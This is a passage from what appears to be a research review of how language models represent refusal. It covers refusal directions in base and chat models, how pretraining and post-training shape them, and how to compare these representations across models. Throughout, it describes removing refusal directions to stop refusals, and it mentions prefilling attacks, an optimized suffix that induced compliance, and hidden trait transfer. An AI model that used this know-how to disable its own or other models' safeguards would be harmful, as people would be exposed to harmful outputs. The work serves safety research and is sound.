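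Models that behave similarly can also differ in ways that affect later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that saw different data in the last stage of pretraining. After the same SFT, the version whose last-stage data focused on safety did not differ significantly in refusal rate from any of the other five, but after the same DPO training, it refused significantly more often than four of them. The effect of DPO therefore depended on what each version had learned before post-training.

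## The view that pretraining data lays down refusal first

If a model's pretraining changes what DPO does to it, refusal may begin before post-training. Pretraining text contains many exchanges in which someone turns down a request, so a base model may already have learned when a refusal is the likely reply. On this view, post-training makes the refusal mechanism stronger and more reliable, but the pretraining data determines most of its form.

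If models first learn refusal from pretraining data, base models should refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. The direction that controls refusal in a chat model should also control it in the base model.

### The refusal direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models and also looked for it in four base models. They took the direction from the chat version of each model, ran harmful and harmless instructions through both versions, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the direction. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

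This test did not add or remove the direction in the base models, so it cannot show what the direction does there. Arditi and colleagues also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. If so, the direction must have some other role before safety training, most likely harm recognition. They measured each activation at a newline right after the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues later found harm recognition in chat models. Weng and colleagues could also detect harm from the activations of all 18 base models they probed. The result is therefore good evidence that pretraining produces a harm signal, but weaker evidence that it produces refusal.

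### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse, however. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat models refused 90 percent.

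The researchers had to present each request to the base models as part of a conversation. Qwen's own chat template worked. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its template, so the researchers changed the labels to call the second speaker "assistant". They gave LLaMA 1 no system prompt, to avoid telling it how an assistant behaves.

They then computed refusal directions in both the base model and the chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and tested both directions in the base model. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the two largely share coordinates and the researchers did not need a rotation like the one Bosco and Srinivasan used. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88 percent and made them refuse harmless requests too. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the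 direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals.

This is the best evidence for the view. In these two models, the chat model's direction controls refusal even before the developer's official post-training begins. The cosine similarities alone could not show this. Transfer from base to post-trained models is less reliable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* finds that base models' directions often work poorly in post-trained models.

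### LLaMA 1 and Pythia

Alibaba and Google trained these Qwen and Gemma models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their pretraining text may therefore include ChatGPT's refusals, and the base models could have learned to refuse from this product of another company's post-training. LLaMA 1 is a better test because Meta collected its web pages before ChatGPT came out. The rest of its data, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the total and probably contained few chatbot refusals.

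LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model built from it, gave long, moralizing explanations. Adding the direction computed from the base model often made the base model say that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. The researchers called these responses "incompetent refusals".

The removal test also failed on the LLaMA 1 base model, which kept refusing. In Vicuna, removing the model's own direction worked, but removing the base model's direction did not. LLaMA 1 could therefore refuse before fine-tuning, but apparently not through the single direction that controls refusal in Vicuna. For this pair of models, fine-tuning seems to have changed the refusal mechanism rather than just strengthening it.

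The researchers also tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. It refused only 13 percent of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all the harmful requests, though many of these refusals were again claims that it was unable to comply. That prompt describes an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it does not mention harm.

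The jump from 13 to 100 percent shows how much a base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt. A base model predicts what the speaker would say next, and a polite assistant is more likely than a criminal's henchman to refuse to help with a crime. The 48 percent average therefore reflects the particular prompts used as well as the models, and a different framing could change it a lot.

### Why LLaMA 1 might differ

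Chatbot text in later pretraining data could explain why the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse in much the same way as their chat versions, but it cannot explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse at all. Ordinary web text may be enough to produce those refusals, since people online often say that they are sorry but don't know how to help.

Qwen and Gemma may also have learned from text that their developers had prepared in other ways. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, and mixed in examples of instructions and answers. It may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, whose training data is less well documented. If so, the "base" model had already received a form of post-training, which would help explain why it shares a refusal direction with the chat model. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. A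 model trained on fewer harmful answers might assign refusals a higher probability by comparison.

Text from another chatbot might pass on a trait that is not visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set up a model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, but generally only if both models had started from the same weights. Small image classifiers showed the same dependence when their shared starting weights were random, so the effect doesn't require shared pretraining. These experiments passed on preferences and broadly misaligned behavior, not refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal. They suggest that ChatGPT's text could teach Gemma to refuse only through visible examples, because the two models do not share starting weights. Hidden transfer is more plausible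 between two chat models built from the same base model.

The remaining possibility is that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model. It sometimes repeated the instruction, and a model that refuses partly out of confusion may have no single direction that causes its refusals. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the removal test worked on Qwen 1.5, which has a fourteenth as many weights. But LLaMA 1 differs from the other two models in its data, architecture and training all at once. Training one model twice, with and without chatbot text, would test the effect of that text directly.

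### Changing the pretraining text on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately added safety material to pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm and rewrote harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which one speaker refuses a request, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson. A 1.7B base model trained on this material completed 11 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 44 percent for a model with standard pretraining.

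Ordinary safety training then brought the attack success rate close to zero for both models. The difference returned after further training on school mathematics problems, which weakened refusal much more in the model with standard pretraining. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the mathematics training, as Maini and colleagues added one kind of text after another to the pretraining data.

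| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

In the second row, removing the unsafe text made the model easier to attack, which counts against the idea that filtering alone taught Gemma to refuse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, of four base models with no post-training, the one that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Filtering could still have contributed to Gemma's refusals, since Google's filter was different and Gemma is larger, but a model probably needs some examples of harm to learn how to respond to it.

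Maini and colleagues show that pretraining can teach a model to refuse and that the effect can outlast later training. But they wrote the refusals into the data themselves, so their work does not show that ordinary web text has this effect.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added safety labels to the training text instead of rewriting it. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe". They inserted each label after its segment and ended the document at the first unsafe label. A 1.7B base model trained on the labeled text gave harmful completions to 2.92 percent of test prompts, compared with 9.89 percent for a model trained on the unlabeled text. For a version whose labels came with short hints connecting one segment to the next, the rate was 1.01 percent.

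Some of this improvement may not be refusal in the usual sense. The model learned that text stops after an unsafe label, so it can begin a harmful answer, label it unsafe and stop. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the setup. Maini and colleagues' standard base model had the same architecture and took the same kind of completion test, but its rate was more than four times the 9.89 percent here.

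To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, Li, Tang and colleagues also added the labels at one stage, both or neither, and included safety examples in every model's post-training. They then used a prefilling attack, which supplies the first few words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

| Safety labels added in | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
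| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining made no difference to this attack unless post-training used them too. With labels in both stages, the model gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as with labels in post-training alone. Pretraining apparently prepared the model to judge its own text, but post-training determined whether it did so when answering a user. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which pretraining strengthened the behavior but was not enough to produce it.

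The last part of pretraining can also affect how well refusal survives later training. The 1B models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, equal to about 1 percent of the preceding tokens. One version was trained on harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts, while another was trained on general web text. The models refused about equally often after SFT. DPO on general preference data, which did not aim to preserve refusal, then cut the web version's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0.

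The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and the effect almost vanished when the text made up just a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. The effect also appeared in a Pythia model and when GRPO replaced DPO. SFT supplied the refusals in every version, so the safety text influenced only how well they persisted.

### Harm signals after safety pretraining

Most of these experiments measured only what the models wrote, but Sam and colleagues also examined their models' internal representations. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material of Maini and colleagues at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. They then trained linear probes on the final layer to separate safe from unsafe web text.

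Introducing the safety material earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate, but only slightly unless the training text also included special tags marking harmful passages. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those first trained on the material after 20 or 60 percent of training, not those with the clearest separation. Clearer separation therefore did not by itself make answers safer, which fits the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety text in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

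Including harm tags from the beginning did help when Sam and colleagues used the model's tag predictions to choose its words. Their search method drops possible continuations that the model is likely to follow with a harm tag. Models that had seen the tags from the beginning were the safest under this method.

Training on harmful text can also sharpen a model's internal signal for harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1B-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. Probes detected toxic language more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The average gain across attention heads was only about one percentage point, but more heads reached high accuracy. Without steering, the models trained on 4chan text wrote more toxic language, but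 steering their activations away from toxicity worked better.

These two studies give good evidence that pretraining data affects how clearly a model represents harm. But they concern unsafe web text and toxic language, and their probes do not test whether the same data creates a direction that controls refusal.

### How refusal training could create the direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives the most direct evidence against the view. It studies OLMo-2 1B, whose developer released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The base model's direction does not control refusal, but after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model has a direction that does.

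Labunets traces the direction to the first word of the example refusals. Each token k in the vocabulary has an output vector w_k, and the model makes a token more likely by moving its last activation h toward that vector. If an example refusal begins with token r, the SFT loss on that token favors this change:

change in h ∝ w_r − Σ p(k) w_k

The sum is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probability p(k) the model currently gives each token. If every refusal begins with the same token, w_r is the same for every harmful request. The activations for requests about bombs, fraud and stalking then all receive a push that contains the same vector, so they can end up sharing one direction even if they had little in common before.

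To measure how concentrated these pushes are, Labunets uses the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest single direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. For the first tokens themselves, the formula reduces to:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80 percent of the refusals begin with "I", and 10 if ten different openings are equally common. When refusals had more varied openings in Labunets' experiments, the stable rank inside the model was also higher, and removing a single direction did less to stop refusals. This agrees with Kim and Kim, who found that a stock opening makes a model more likely to link certain prompts with a fixed reply.

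The explanation is incomplete. The changes that Labunets computed from the first tokens only partly matched the refusal direction, and the study covers one small model. The explanation is also compatible with the model learning a harm signal in pretraining, which SFT could then connect to a stock apology.

The same calculation might account for the Qwen and Gemma results. Pretraining, like SFT, trains a model to predict the next token, so chatbot refusals in the pretraining text would push activations in the same way. A base model could then acquire a refusal direction before post-training, while LLaMA 1, which saw almost no such text, would not. But OLMo-2 is recent enough that its pretraining text probably contains chatbot refusals too, and its base model still lacked a working direction. Either the amount of such text matters, or a 1B model needs more of it, or OLMo-2 differs from Qwen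 and Gemma in some other way.

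## What counts as the same representation in two models

Researchers mean different things when they say that two models represent refusal in the same way. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that Llama and Falcon-Mamba do, because a direction from Llama, once rotated, controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that three versions of Llama refuse in different ways, because different components have the largest effects in each. Both findings could be true of the same pair of models, so part of the disagreement about architecture and training comes from the choice of test.

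The table lists six tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds in both models | Both models carry the information | Whether they use it, and in what form they store it |
| Both models rank prompts alike | Some property of the prompts affects both models similarly | Whether that property is harm |
| Two directions have a high cosine similarity | The directions point the same way, if the models share coordinates | Whether the directions have the same effect |
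| One space maps onto the other | The models arrange the same inputs similarly | Whether the match extends to refusal |
| A transferred direction changes behavior | The direction affects refusal in both models | Whether both models compute refusal the same way |
| The same components do the work | The computation itself is similar | Whether the components respond to the same requests |

### Probes and rankings

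Almost any two capable models pass the probe test. Probes separate harmful from harmless requests in Llama, Falcon-Mamba, and even models that no longer refuse. But researchers usually fit a new probe to each model, so two models can both pass while storing the information in quite different forms.

A researcher can compare rankings by scoring a set of prompts along each model's own direction and checking whether the same prompts score highly in both. This works for any two models because it compares scores rather than coordinates. But the scores can agree for reasons that have little to do with harm.

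One researcher compared nine models from five families, ranging in size from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million weights, to Llama-3.1-8B. The set included both base and chat versions. The researcher computed a direction in each model from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and scored 100 harmful requests along it. Each model's ranking closely matched the consensus of the other eight, with an average AUROC of 0.963. Base models, which rarely refused, ranked the requests almost exactly as chat models did.

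The researcher then checked what the direction measured, using 20 sets of four sentences. A set might contain a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a factual statement about each. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its score on the direction far more than whether it was harmful. Measured by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, the effect of grammatical form averaged 0.64 and the effect of harm averaged 0.08.

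The agreement among the nine models is therefore mostly evidence that they respond similarly to the form of a request. All 100 original requests were commands, so the contrast between commands and statements cannot fully explain why the models ranked them alike. The researcher suggests that the models responded to how closely each request resembled a typical instruction. The researcher also suspects that harm has no linear representation, but the experiment does not show this. A direction can respond strongly to grammar and still separate harmful from harmless requests with the same grammar, as Bosco and Srinivasan's probes did.

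Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with harm directions. In 21 of their 25 datasets, harm scores for shared prompts had correlations of about 0.99 between chat models from separate pretraining runs. But in 71 of the 75 runs, the last token of the request explained at least 97 percent of the variation in scores. The directions apparently reflected how a request ended, since 84 percent of the harmful instructions used to compute them ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. When only prompts with the same last token were compared, the correlation fell to 0.74.

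### When cosine similarity means something

The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is valid only if both vectors use the same coordinates.

Suppose someone copies a model and rotates its residual stream by 90 degrees, along with all the weights that read from it or write to it. The copy computes the same answers, but a vector that is (3, 4) in the original becomes (−4, 3) in the copy, and the cosine between the two is 0.

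Separately trained models differ in much this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models trained with different random seeds and found that the best rotation from one model to another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. So the cosine of 0.01 that Bosco and Srinivasan measured between Llama and Falcon-Mamba before alignment is what chance would produce, whether or not the models have anything in common.

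Raw cosines are meaningful when two models start from the same pretrained weights, because the models still share most of their coordinates. Longer training makes the comparison less reliable. McCann found that the rotation between an early checkpoint and the final checkpoint of one Pythia run was about half as large as the rotation between separate runs.

Even with shared coordinates, models with similar cosines can behave very differently. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on versions of Mistral-7B after three further rounds of training. With plain fine-tuning, the cosine with the original refusal direction was 0.74 and the refusal rate was 15 percent. With a method that replays earlier examples during the new training, the cosine was 0.72 and the refusal rate was 99 percent. Labunets found a milder case in OLMo-2, where the refusal direction stayed closely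 aligned from SFT onward, but removing it stopped more refusals in the later versions than in the SFT version.

Cosines can still be useful for monitoring related models. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a modified model's activations for harmful requests align with the refusal direction of the official chat model. They turned this into a score, which correlated at 0.93 with how often 18 modified versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen avoided harmful answers. They had to calibrate the score separately for each family because raw cosines are not comparable between families. Some models also broke the pattern. Two Llama variants had average cosines of 0.07 and 0.06 on harmful requests, but complied with 28 and 94 percent of them.

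### Mapping one model onto another

Fitting a map between two models removes the difference in coordinates, but some mapping tests are easy to pass. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each model's layers were to one another and found that the resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 across three random seeds. The runs therefore arranged information across their layers in similar ways, but this is little evidence about how they represent any particular concept.

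In a harder test, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model and used it to reconstruct another model's activations. In most layers, the result was worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. Individual features matched less well. Their activity in the two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. So a rotation can recover most of the overall geometry and still miss much of what individual features respond to.

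Different tests can give different answers about the same models, as they did for Chang and colleagues' 1B models. The table covers 12 chat models with the same architecture and safety training, built from three pretraining runs on one dataset.

| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores along each model's own refusal direction | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
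| Cosine of the two refusal directions | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Effect of removing the other model's direction | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| The same, after a rotation | not needed | 0.90 |
| Correlation in which jailbreaks work | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The removal effects are relative to removing the model's own direction, so 1 means the other model's direction worked equally well. Two models from different pretraining runs look unrelated by cosine similarity, closely related by transfer after rotation, and only moderately similar in how they score individual prompts. None of these differences comes from architecture, data or training method.

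The rotation behind the transfer result may depend largely on how the models represent the chat template. About half of the activations that Chang and colleagues used to fit the rotation came from template tokens, which are the same for every prompt. When they left out those activations, the cosine between the rotated direction and the target model's own direction fell from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30 in the models they checked.

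Closer alignment also did not mean better transfer. In three models, the rotated directions had a cosine of about 0.5 with the model's own direction but worked at least 90 percent as well. In three others, the cosines were above 0.9 but the rotated directions worked only 59 to 79 percent as well. Chang and colleagues conclude that rotation can transfer a refusal direction between models, but that successful transfer does not prove it is the same direction the second model already had.

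### Comparing components

Two models can behave almost identically while relying on different components. McCann trained five copies of a tiny transformer with 104,000 weights to check whether brackets match. The copies shared fixed input and output weights and differed only in their random seed. McCann aligned each of the other four with the first, including the order of its attention heads, then removed ten components from each copy, one at a time. The intact copies produced nearly the same outputs, but the effects of removing corresponding components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

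This toy model shows that chance alone can change which components matter, though refusal may be more or less variable. Chance could also explain the shift from attention to MLP blocks in Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models.

### Whether refusal has one direction

Comparing one refusal direction from each model assumes that each model has only one. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this assumption in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They searched for a direction by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations, adjusting a random vector until it passed the removal and addition tests and removing it barely changed answers to harmless requests.

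They then searched for several perpendicular vectors whose mixtures would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

These mixtures form a cone. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, so (0.6, 0.8) is inside it and (0.6, −0.8) is not. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions from the larger cones worked less reliably. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

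Two edges of a cone of refusal directions both control refusal in the same model, even though the cosine between them is 0. A low cosine between two models' refusal directions, even in shared coordinates, may therefore mean only that the method returned directions from different parts of similar cones.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore looked for directions whose strength at every layer stayed the same when they removed the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction.

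This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part, but a search by gradient descent can also find directions that the model rarely uses. A check for this used text optimized to weaken one of the independent directions. Adding it to the end of harmful requests made the model comply 36 percent of the time, so prompts can at least affect that direction. All the directions came from training toward the same target answers, so the method may have missed others.

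### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues asked in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* whether models use different directions when they refuse for different reasons. They computed 11 directions from requests such as hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-it, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

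Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough usually made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how they refused. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to answers about being an AI, while the hate speech direction usually led to objections about safety or ethics.

Removing a direction gave less consistent results. The first three rows of the table use a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from one dataset's safety-related requests. The last row uses a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

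| Test | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused after adding the safety direction | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Refusals that stopped after removing it | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Refusals that stopped after removing the mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Adding the safety direction suggests that Qwen and Gemma represent refusal in the same way, but removing it suggests that they do not. The models look similar again with the mixed direction, so the gap in the third row probably does not mean that Gemma lacks a common refusal signal. The layer and token position also differed between models, which could explain part of the gap. The removal results are also less reliable than the addition results. The paper reports that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which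 is hard to reconcile with the small effects of most single directions on this set of requests.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. In each of three Gemma layers, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only one or a few lists and matched a topic or style, such as legal disclaimers. The exact size of this shared core is uncertain, because only some features ever become active at a given token, and lists this long would overlap substantially anyway. The success of the mixed direction is better evidence that a core exists.

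### A shared core with different additions

A simple calculation shows how a core could produce this pattern. Suppose that each refusal direction is the sum of a core (3, 0, 0) and an addition of its own:

r₁ = (3, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 0) = (3, 3, 0)

r₂ = (3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (3, 0, 3)

The cosine between them is 9/18, or 0.5, which is typical of the 11 directions. Adding either one adds the whole core, so both cause refusals. But removing r₁ from an activation of (3, 0, 3) leaves (1.5, −1.5, 3), which still contains half of the core, possibly enough for the model to refuse.

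*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a vector computed from safety data into parts for topics such as hacking, explosives and misinformation, plus a part for rejection. If two developers trained on these topics in different proportions, their models could have different refusal directions made from similar parts. The wording of refusals in the training data could also matter, since Labunets found that more varied openings spread the refusal signal over more directions.

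If pretraining supplies the core and post-training supplies the additions, models could share part of their refusal mechanism and still differ because of how their developers trained them. There is some evidence that the additions differ, because the direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse by citing its limitations, while Llama and Qwen most often cited safety. There is less evidence that the core is the same, because Joad and colleagues found the core by comparing kinds of refusal within a model, not across models. To test whether Gemma's core corresponds to Llama's, researchers would have to map one model's representations onto the other's and show that the core transfers better than the additions.

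### How much changes by chance

A difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated measurements of one model. The simplest way to repeat the measurement is to recompute the direction from different prompts. Huang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using five prompt sets, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.89 to 0.97.

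Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts of each type from the same category and got average cosines of about 0.96 or higher between the resulting directions. The less stable directions in Nguyen and colleagues' trained Qwen models had cosines of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with above 0.9 in Llama and Gemma. A difference that would be meaningful in Llama could therefore be noise in Qwen.

Switching datasets has a larger effect. Joad and colleagues compared directions from their main pool of prompts with one from XSTest, and the cosine averaged 0.70. The cosines between kinds of refusal are lower, at 0.4 to 0.6, so they probably reflect real differences. The 11 kinds came from four datasets, but their directions did not group by dataset, which also suggests that the source of the prompts is not the main reason the directions differ.

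Random variation in post-training makes little difference. In Chang and colleagues' models, changing only the order of the post-training examples gave refusal directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, about the same as changing the prompts. Variation in pretraining matters much more, and fixing the seed does not remove it. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with the same seed, so each run had the same starting weights and data order. Small differences in how graphics processors calculate still made the runs diverge. Jailbreak success on the resulting chat models correlated at 0.844, barely more than the 0.814 between runs with different seeds.

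The same variation affects both which prompts models fail on and how often they fail. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of pretraining datasets by how often jailbreaks worked on one model trained on each. In 23.4 percent of these comparisons, averaging all six models per dataset reversed the order.

Comparisons of individual features also depend on the autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained autoencoders with new seeds and found matches for 92 percent of features in one with 512 features, but only 55 percent in one with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that about 93 percent of features matched in a 15-feature autoencoder, compared with about 30 percent reported for large ones. When a feature seems to exist in only one of two models, the other model's autoencoder may have missed it.

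These measurements of pretraining noise come from models with at most 1 billion weights. Chang and colleagues note that another group pretrained ten 7B models that differed only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each. No such repeated runs exist for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that most refusal research compares. Moderate differences between them, such as the different depths of the heads that Son and colleagues found in Gemma, may therefore be due to chance.

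## What comparing a model before and after safety training shows

Comparing a chat model with its base model isolates the effects of post-training. Developers start post-training from the base model's weights, so the two versions share an architecture, a pretraining dataset and the random effects of the same pretraining run.

Comparing a model before and after safety training can test whether the training creates a representation or connects an existing one to refusal. The base model might already represent harm and be able to refuse, with only a weak link between the two. Safety training would then only strengthen that link. Alternatively, it might build a direction that had no role in the base model.

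### Truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and an SFT model that another group trained from the same base on the public Tülu 3 dataset. The researchers first looked for a truthfulness direction, which is the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China."

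The truthfulness direction barely changed between the base and Instruct models. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as a probe trained on the Instruct model itself, with accuracy ranging from 2.3 points lower to 3.8 points higher across six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using its own. Factual knowledge stayed in the same places too. Maps of the layers and tokens where patching changed the answer correlated at 0.98 or higher between the two models.

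Refusal directions changed much more. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both trained models. The researchers then removed each direction from the Instruct model on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones.

| Direction used in the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
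| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The contrast with truthfulness is real, but differences in measurement probably exaggerate it. The researchers took all three truthfulness directions from the same layer and token position. For refusal, they picked the direction that worked best in each model, and the positions differed: the last token of the prompt in the Instruct model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the fourth-to-last in the base model. The chat templates also differed. In the base model's template, the fourth-to-last token is roughly where the request ends, and Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness at that point. The base model's direction may therefore represent mostly harm, and the Instruct model's mostly the decision to refuse.

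### Two recipes applied to one base model

The most useful result in the table comes from the SFT model's direction. Two groups trained the same base model with different data and methods, and removing the SFT model's direction from the other group's model stopped almost two-thirds of its refusals. General disturbance to the model cannot explain this, because removing the base model's direction in the same way had almost no effect.

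The two recipes thus produced overlapping refusal directions. This could be because both started from the same weights or because their training data contained similar example refusals. The gap between 1 and 36 percent must come from post-training or from the different token positions, since the architecture and pretraining were identical.

The 36 percent depends on how easily each model stops refusing, as well as on how much the recipes have in common. Removing the SFT model's direction from that model lowered refusals only from 99 to 79 percent, a much smaller drop than removing it from the Instruct model caused. The researchers suggest that the SFT model refuses more readily in general and that Meta's later DPO training reduced this tendency. A model with a strong tendency to refuse could lose one direction and still have enough of the signal left to refuse.

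The two recipes look almost identical on the addition test, at 98 and 100 percent. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern for different kinds of refusal within one model. A shared core to which each recipe adds something different would explain the result here as well.

### Why transfer works better from chat to base

The direction from Llama's base model did not control refusal in the Instruct model, but in the earlier tests on Qwen and Gemma, directions from the chat models did control refusal in the base models. These results are compatible if safety training mainly strengthens an existing link.

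Suppose each activation has two numbers, one that represents harm and one that triggers refusal, and that both models refuse when the second number is above 2. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests average (3, 1) in the base model, which complies, and (3, 4) in the chat model, which refuses. Since the harmless averages are zero, (3, 1) and (3, 4) are also the models' difference-in-means directions.

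Adding the chat model's direction to a harmless request in the base model raises the trigger to 4, so the base model refuses. Adding the base model's direction to a harmless request in the chat model raises the trigger only to 1, so the chat model still answers. Removing the base model's direction from a harmful request in the chat model changes (3, 4) to (−0.9, 2.7), and the model still refuses.

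In this example, safety training didn't create either number. It only made harmful requests activate the trigger more strongly, yet the base model's direction still fails in the chat model. That failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training built something new. It may only mean that a difference in means can't find the trigger in a model that rarely uses it.

Llama's base model fits this explanation. It refused 21 percent of harmful requests, and removing its own direction reduced that only to 17 percent, so the direction was not the main cause of its refusals. A better test would be to add the Instruct model's direction to the base model. If the base model began to refuse, some mechanism linking that direction to refusal must have existed before post-training.

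Results for the other families also vary more than the paper's conclusion of "limited forward transferability" implies. The table shows the effect of removing each direction from the chat models of two other families.

| Chat model | Nothing removed | Its own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |

The base model's direction stopped most refusals in Qwen but few in Gemma. The researchers used the last token in both versions of both models, so a difference in token position cannot explain Gemma's result. Adding the base model's direction made Qwen refuse 27 percent of harmless requests and Gemma 9 percent, compared with 68 and 75 percent for the chat models' own directions. Post-training apparently changes refusal more in some models than in others, and the Qwen result fits reuse of the base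 model's direction better than replacement.

### How a crosscoder works

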